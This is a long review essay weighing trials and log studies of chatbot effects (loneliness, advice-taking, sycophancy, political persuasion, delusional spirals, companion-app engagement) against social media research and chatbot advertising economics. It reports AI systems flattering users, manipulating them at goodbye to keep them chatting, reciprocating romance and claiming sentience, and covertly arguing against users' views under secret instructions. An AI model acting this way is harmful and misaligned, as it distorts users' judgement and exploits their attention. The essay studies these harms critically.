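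They then had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week, while others only answered questions about their loneliness. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during an average session, and afterwards it was about 5.5 points lower than in the survey-only group. But loneliness also declined over the week in the survey-only group, and the gap between the groups did not measurably widen. The chatbot seems to have given about the same temporary relief each day, and the benefit did not build up. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), which could bias the comparison between groups, though the fall within sessions does not depend on that comparison.

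A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is often cited for the opposite conclusion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started.

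The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, however, so a person whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. Every group also used a chatbot, which left no comparison group without one. Participants on the whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

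The randomised comparisons had more mixed results. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The largest of these differences was 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than people free to choose their topics. The adjustment for time makes the results harder to interpret, because the voices changed how long people talked. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Someone who spent five minutes a day was therefore a light user in the first group but a heavy user in the second, so the adjustment may compare different sorts of people.

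Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice after the conversation ends. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also offered advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

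The advice did not measurably help them. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt a little worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. By then, 6% to 8% of people in every group had noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, which suggests that about this many people get worse in any few weeks. Since the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, although fewer than 1% of people would have needed this.

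### Being told that you are right

The most distinctive chatbot trials concern sycophancy, which training on human approval tends to encourage. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a response that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

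People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, as one might expect when people have no history with the other party. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but Cheng and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory.

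In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the response came from a person. These participants trusted the response more and rated it as better, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict no more than the same words did when labelled as AI. The effect therefore seems to come from the agreement, and a flattering friend could presumably produce it too. Cheng and colleagues argue that chatbots pose a distinct danger because they agree more often than people do and are available at any hour. Across eleven models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

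The "dependence" in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper is a stated willingness to use the chatbot again, which was 13% higher after flattery. This is much milder than the distress at separation that Fang and colleagues asked about. Cheng and colleagues also compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved and had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral responses as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, with flattery leaving them roughly where they started.

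Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which they built by having a second model strip validating language from the replies. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes are not identical to those Cheng and colleagues measured, but they are similar enough to suggest that the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

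The researchers mainly wanted to know how flattery affects people's other relationships. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had been flattered expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to discuss the matter further (by 0.26). The paper's title says that people feel this greater effort over time, but the finding is based on predictions about a future conversation, made after one conversation with a chatbot.

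In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, with twelve conversations over three weeks for those given a chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, but they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think they were less satisfied mostly because the chatbot now seemed almost as understanding as the people in their lives, which made those people seem less special.

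Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes before the trial, but only the preference for the chatbot's advice changed. Flattered users felt no less understood by other people, were no less intellectually humble, and did not rate themselves further above the average person. The last result conflicts with an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues (2025), which found that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and inflated their opinion of themselves on traits such as intelligence. The results may differ because inflated self-regard fades between sessions or depends on the subject of the conversation.

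Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. Critics of click-based ranking had recommended this kind of feedback, a considered choice after direct comparison. A majority still preferred the chatbot that left people less satisfied with their friends in the three-week study.

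### Political persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion on a larger scale than any other effect in this literature. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some instead read a 200-word message written by the model. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after.

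Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than a static message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive. The static messages must therefore have shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A short text of the sort that campaigns have always sent can achieve roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

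Tailoring replies to each person, an ability cited as one argument for the novelty of chatbots, hardly helped in this trial. Giving the models information about the participant's views and background added less than half a point on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked much better, and agreement with a model rose with the number of checkable claims it made. The claims also became less reliable, with the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate falling from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, much as Chai selected the most engaging one, made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up did no better.

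Quantity also explains most of the models' advantage over human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion debaters who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive, but they also wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

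A chatbot's effect on people's opinions does not reliably predict its effect on their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Of the strategies tested, giving information was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet made the same donations whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Maier, Wong and colleagues used their chatbot to advise people on the decision, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used theirs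 to win support for a cause.

All these participants had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant used by one randomly chosen group had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

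| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert campaign mostly failed because the assistant had few chances to bring up the subject. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they expected almost everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page for all participants, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, presumably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than an argument.

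Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot in conditions closer to everyday life, as the social media trials did, and found an effect about a tenth of the size seen in the survey evidence. They compare it to the effect of campaign advertisements. The gap in persuasiveness between chatbots and feeds, whose effects on attitudes in 2020 were too small to detect, therefore looks smaller than the surveys suggested. A company could still have a large influence on people who bring a political question to its chatbot, since they raise the subject themselves. Usage records are needed to tell how many people do this.

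### New harms or new questions?

The table sets out the main trials that lasted longer than one sitting, together with the largest or most informative single-session studies.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social media** | | | |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | About 1,700, 4 weeks | Staying on Facebook | Well-being up 0.09 SD, overall polarisation index down 0.16 SD |
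| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | About 2,000, 12 weeks | No tool for setting limits | Use down 22 minutes a day |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | 35,442, 6 weeks | Leaving for one week | Emotional state up 0.04 to 0.06 SD, polarisation unchanged |
| Milli and colleagues | 806, one session | Posts in time order | Angry political posts 62% against 52% |
| Guess and colleagues | About 45,000, 3 months | Usual ranking | Less time spent, polarisation unchanged |
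| **Chatbots** | | | |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 finishers, 7 days | Surveys only | Loneliness after a chat 5.5 points lower out of 100 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, 4 weeks | Text against voice | Dependence up to 0.11 lower with voice, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat and a follow-up | Talking about hobbies | Advice followed by 76% against 60%, no lasting gain in well-being |
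| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800, one chat | A disapproving chatbot | "In the right" up 1.04 out of 7, willingness to repair down 0.49 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social contact down 0.20 SD |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977, one chat | A static message | 41% to 52% more persuasive |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160, 8 weeks | An unmodified assistant | Attitude shifted 0.034 SD |

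(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The social media and chatbot trials both measured mood and time spent. The effects on mood were fairly similar. Leaving Facebook improved it a little, and chatbots gave short-lived relief with no sustained gain or loss. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the three kinds of chatbot did not differ in their effect on how people generally felt. The results on time are harder to compare, because the social media trials measured hours that people had chosen to spend, whereas most chatbot trials required a minimum number of minutes or messages. Fang and colleagues' participants spent an extra two minutes a day with the expressive voice, which is one of the few signs in these trials of a design feature increasing the time people spend.

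The social media and chatbot trials barely overlap on polarisation. Social media researchers measured hostility between parties and the distance between their supporters' views, while chatbot persuasion researchers measured whether a person moved towards an assigned position. A chatbot that argues against people's existing views, as Velez and colleagues' did, would if anything bring the two sides closer together. Rathje and colleagues' work on sycophancy is the closest chatbot equivalent to the social media research on polarisation.

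Chatbot and social media trials differ on dependence mostly in the questionnaires they used. Part of this outcome is not specific to chatbots. Fang and colleagues' measure of problematic use covers excessive and compulsive use of digital technology in general, and *Digital Addiction* was entirely about self-control. Their other measure, emotional dependence, covers feeling distress when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. The Facebook trials did not measure this for Facebook. Some users might well have reported it, though perhaps about their friends on Facebook rather than the product. After a week with ChatGPT, participants' average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so there was little of it to study.

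The evidence on moral self-assessment is stronger. The experiments randomised the flattery, and its effect on how people judged their own quarrels was large by the standards of this field and appeared with both real and invented conflicts. None of the feed trials measured whether people thought they had been right in an argument, so feeds could have the same effect. A person who posts a grievance to sympathetic followers may get the same reassurance. But an ordinary feed responds to a private quarrel only if the user makes it public, and then other people can disagree. Cheng and colleagues took their standard of honest disapproval from a social media site where strangers had told posters that they were in the wrong.

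The evidence so far supports a real effect of chatbot flattery on moral judgement, but little is known about whether people would have fared better with whatever they used before. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning people with a recent quarrel to discuss it with a chatbot, a friend or an online forum, or to keep it to themselves, and then asking all of them the same questions.

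### What short, paid trials miss

Payment affects who takes part as well as what they do. Allcott and colleagues' 2018 trial left out everyone who wanted $102 or more to give up Facebook for a month, which probably excluded some of the people most attached to it. The chatbot trials recruited members of the public and told them to chat. Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app, and they spent an average of about five minutes a day with ChatGPT. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. These trials include hardly any of the people critics worry about, who talk to a companion for hours every night.

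None of these trials took a chatbot away from people who already relied on it, so there is no chatbot equivalent of the Facebook deactivation experiments. Such a trial could test Stein's prediction that abruptly losing a companion chatbot is harder on people than taking a break from a social media feed. It would also raise ethical problems that the Facebook trials did not, if the people most worth studying are those who might be hurt by losing the chatbot.

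Ethical constraints limit the other trials too. Cheng and colleagues steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts, and Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied a single structured conversation in the general population instead of people in crisis. These choices were responsible, but they mean that the trials provide the least evidence about the most serious harms. Much of their data is also self-reported. Participants who think the researchers expect them to follow a chatbot's advice may say that they did, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge.

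Small trials also cannot rule out rare harms. If a study of 981 people finds no cases of some serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule for zero observed cases. Luettgau and colleagues put the number of GPT-4o users at around 800 million, and 0.3% of that would be about 2.4 million people.

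## Logs and interviews from real use

Logs and interviews can reach the heavy users whom the chatbot trials mostly missed. But these people were not randomly assigned, so the results depend heavily on who was included.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chatbot histories of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide. Many of the participants came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o where the model is known. The largest log has 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day from the user and chatbot combined. About half of the participants came to believe in their own theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

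The researchers used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings, and checked 560 labels by hand. For the chatbot's romantic messages, the model's labels matched the human majority in 19 of 20 cases. But when it flagged messages as giving the user or their ideas grand significance, human raters agreed in only 4 of 13 cases, so the estimate that 37.5% of chatbot messages did this is probably too high.

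After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a chatbot message that misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, they went on for over 50% longer. To get these figures, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation for each code:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × code + c × position + error

"Code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 otherwise, and "position" is the fraction of the conversation already completed. Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^b is the ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it, at the same position. If b is 0.7, for example, the rest of the conversation is about twice as long with the code.

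The equation would give a similar answer if romance simply occurred in long conversations, so this result doesn't show that romance kept people talking. Suppose someone flirts with a chatbot halfway through a 200-message conversation, when 100 messages remain, and asks for a recipe halfway through a 20-message conversation, when 10 remain. The equation would attribute the difference to romance, even if the flirting began only because the conversation had already gone on a long time.

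The equation also does not adjust for who the user is. People who want a romantic partner may have longer conversations with a chatbot about everything. Moore and colleagues allowed for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated the margins of error, but this does not remove differences between people. Some participants also devised rituals to carry "their" chatbot's memory from one session to the next. They had a reason to stay in one long thread when others would have opened a new one, so a longer conversation may not mean more time spent.

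Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, although they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations. Comparing each person's romantic conversations with their other ones would give better evidence of causation. An experiment that varied whether the chatbot returned affection would give stronger evidence still, but it would be hard to justify with vulnerable people.

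The order of messages is somewhat more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The chatbots evidently often reciprocated, though a romantic role-play that had already begun would produce the same pattern.

The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Their sample therefore cannot show how common these spirals are or which features distinguish them from long conversations that end well.

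### How often conversations go wrong

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or does next.

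One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, was distortion of reality, for instance when the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis.

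The rates varied by subject. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

A problem that appears in few conversations may still affect a larger share of people. If severe distortion occurred in conversations at random, about half of people who start 20 conversations a week, or about 1,000 a year, would encounter it within a year. In reality it probably affects a much smaller group repeatedly, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell how small that group is.

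Users usually took an active part in the distortion by asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion and building on its emphatic agreement. The chatbot rarely fabricated things outright. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Another 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message drafted by the chatbot and then felt that it did not sound like them.

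Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average in conversations with signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted or made judgements against their own values.

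This supports the concern that approval is a poor guide to what serves people, but only a minority of users may rate a conversation, and they may have liked something else about it. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. This suggests that the reward model had not inherited the full bias of users' ratings.

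Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users may have begun to confide more in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

The automatic grading adds uncertainty. Over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" grade passes this test even if the human chose "severe". The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

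### Goodbyes and unprompted messages

Some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, which people rarely do with a social media feed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Unlike a feed, a chatbot that receives a farewell can respond to the decision to leave before the person has gone.

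The researchers tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. Replies did so in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish.

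The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. No real user sent the farewells in the audit, although the abstract describes them as "real farewells". The conversations were also too short to show how the apps treat someone who has been talking to the same companion for months.

The audit does not establish why the apps responded as they did. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye even if nobody optimised it for engagement. Chai had the lowest rate of such responses among the five apps, although its early scoring rule counted every final reply as a failure.

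To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Further messages from the user, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
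| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the ordinary goodbye did, though usually not by much. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is relative to a starting point close to zero. The most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer, partly because they had to answer to find out what the chatbot would tell them.

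Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. Among a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, as they might have with a person. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured engagement only in the minutes after a goodbye could therefore mistake a harmful tactic for a successful one, as with Facebook's extra notifications.

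Companion apps can also message users first, much as social media apps send notifications. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this with Lita, an experimental companion that nine of their colleagues used on Slack for about a month. When Lita replied to a user, the user sent another message within an hour 72.6% of the time. After an unprompted message from Lita, the figure was 22.4% (96 of 428). Both figures include the first author's account.

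The difference is weak evidence that replies are more engaging than notifications, because people who have just written to a chatbot are already in a conversation, while an unprompted message may reach them in a meeting. A better test would withhold some unprompted messages at random and count how often people wrote to Lita anyway.

Lita's users were not very attached to it. When asked whether they would miss talking to it, they gave an average score only about a quarter of the way up the scale, although six of the nine said one of the best things about it was that it started conversations. A software error prevented Lita from combining related observations in Japanese, and it discarded 73.6% of what it had recorded about users' habits. The people who talked to it most tended to have the largest share discarded. These results come from nine colleagues using a faulty prototype, so they are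 a poor guide to how commercial companions keep their customers.

### Memory and agreement

A better memory may make a chatbot more useful, but it can also make the chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues from MIT and Penn State recorded two weeks of everyday chatbot use by 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then gave five models information from these conversations, along with the kind of Reddit dilemma that Cheng and colleagues used, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing.

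A short memory profile of the student increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with the profile, but it agreed 25% more when given the student's conversation history and 15% more after an artificial conversation that contained nothing about the student. Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the history, so memory does not always make a model more sycophantic.

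In political explanations, models reflected a student's views more closely only when they could infer those views from the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

Jain and colleagues recruited students who already used language models at least four days a week, so the sample was not typical of the public. The dilemmas were not the students' own, and the researchers did not measure whether greater agreement made anyone use the chatbot for longer. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice test preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so memory might keep people using a chatbot partly by making it more flattering. But neither team followed the same users to see whether memory increased flattery and whether that flattery then kept them using the chatbot.

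### Why people keep going back

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work, study or other practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. Some could not afford therapy or had lost access to it after moving or changing jobs. Others had friends but did not want to burden them.

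Users valued the chatbot because it was cheap, available at any hour and did not seem to judge them. For most, it filled gaps in their existing support and did not replace it. This complicates any comparison with compulsive scrolling, because a person may return often to a chatbot that is helping them, or that is the only help available.

Participants nevertheless described problems familiar to critics of social media. One complained that the system "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it sent one more message promising not to bother them. A man who had built a romantic persona described feeling withdrawal after cutting back from several hours of use at a time. He also said that a change to GPT-4o had "lobotomized" the persona, which lends some support to Stein's prediction that people will grieve when they suddenly lose a companion.

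Several participants had written instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, which is the sort of signal that takes little effort and helps users in Shirali's model. But participants found they had to keep correcting the chatbot, which is probably hardest when someone is upset and most wants reassurance.

Vecchione and colleagues attribute much of this to companies optimising for engagement. Their interviews are good evidence of how people experienced the products, but much weaker evidence of why the products behaved that way. A chatbot may end with a question because the company wants a longer conversation, or because the people who rated its training examples found such questions helpful. The study also recruited only current, regular users, so it could not include people who had tried a chatbot for emotional support and stopped before the study began.

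### How much attention chatbots take

OpenAI's usage data suggest that personal use now makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work-related requests fell from 51.6% of consumer requests in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. The figures, which OpenAI released on 26 October 2026, come from a monthly sample of one million messages from adults. A language model classifies each message as related to work, school or neither.

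The sample excludes ChatGPT's enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If employers moved staff to enterprise accounts and programmers switched to Codex, the share of work in the sample would fall even if people used AI for work as much as before. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business use. The sample also excludes people who deleted their accounts or opted out.

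If total consumer requests grew by more than about 60% over the period, the number of work requests rose even though their share fell. The remaining 67.8% includes schoolwork and is not mainly companionship. Practical guidance has been the largest topic overall since March 2025. Writing, the largest topic in mid-2024, fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of requests.

Other estimates suggest that many people have tried chatbots for emotional purposes, but such uses make up a small share of conversations. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude concern emotional support, advice or companionship. These figures are compatible because a survey counts people who tried such a use only once, while a share of conversations gives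 more weight to frequent users.

None of these figures measures time. A single request may take ten seconds or start a conversation that lasts all evening. In Vecchione and colleagues' diary study, sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, but the eight participants had sought out chatbots for support. The trials add only two rough figures. Fang and colleagues' volunteers spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and people who left Facebook in 2018 gained about an hour a day. These studies covered people and periods too different to establish whether a typical user now gives more attention to chatbots or to social media.

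The logs and interviews also do not show whether chatbot use displaces use of attention-economy platforms. Researchers would need to track people's use of each before and after they started using a chatbot, and compare them with similar people who did not. Screen-time records alone could mislead, since some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants kept a chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked.

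## Advertising and revenue in chatbot businesses

A social media company can usually make more money from a longer visit because it can show more advertisements. Chatbot companies also sell subscriptions and charge customers for the computing they use, and every reply costs the company money to produce. Whether they profit from holding people's attention therefore depends on how the user pays.

### What a heavy user is worth

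Suppose that each reply costs a company 1 cent in computing. The company could show advertisements that bring in an average of 1.5 cents per reply, charge a flat $20 a month, or charge 2 cents per reply. With these invented numbers, its monthly profit from one user would be:

| | 300 replies a month | 3,000 replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.50 | $15 |
| Flat subscription | $17 | −$10 |
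| Payment per use | $3 | $30 |

Advertising rewards heavier use only when the extra use brings in more money than it costs. A feed meets that condition easily because it mostly shows posts that other people have already made. Cost matters more for a chatbot. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports an estimated computing bill of $9 billion or more for OpenAI in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that people on the free plan can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

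Under a flat subscription the heavy user loses the company money, which seems to remove the motive for keeping anyone talking. The usual reply is that subscribers who rarely open a product cancel it. If the chance of cancelling is the same every month, the company can expect to earn this from a subscriber in total:

total profit = monthly profit ÷ monthly chance of cancelling

If a subscriber who gets 300 replies a month has a 20% chance of cancelling each month, that person is worth $85. A subscriber who gets 1,000 replies a month brings in only $10 a month, but with a 5% monthly chance of cancelling would be worth $200. The ideal customer returns often enough to keep paying and asks for little each time. In Meta's terms for its AI characters, a subscription rewards breadth more than depth.

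OpenAI's conduct partly supports the reply. In 2025 it set a goal of raising daily users by 5%, before ChatGPT carried advertisements. But the company may already have been considering them. Digiday reports that in May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, to run its applications. Two months later Sam Altman said he was "not totally against" advertisements.

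Payment per use depends least on attention, since an AI agent that works through the night earns the seller money while nobody is watching. The seller has a reason to favour long answers and unnecessary steps, though business customers can see what they spend and compare suppliers. A company that pays per use for a model to run a companion app may still sell its own users' attention.

### ChatGPT's first year of advertising

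OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In May it added a self-service system for advertisers and let them pay per click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). In early December Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said annualised advertising revenue had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

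An annualised rate takes revenue from a recent period and scales it up to twelve months. A rate of $3 billion can mean $250 million earned in a month or about $8.2 million earned in a single day. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for advertisers, so the latest figure may not last. It is also much larger than what OpenAI has earned from advertising so far. If the rate rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, OpenAI's advertising revenue for 2026 will be roughly $900 million, less than 3% of the $35 billion it has projected for the year from all sources.

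Meta, by contrast, gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Forecasters expected advertisers worldwide to spend $513 billion online in 2025, and even the Cyber Monday rate is about 0.6% of that. OpenAI's advertising business is still small, and the company earns most of its money in other ways.

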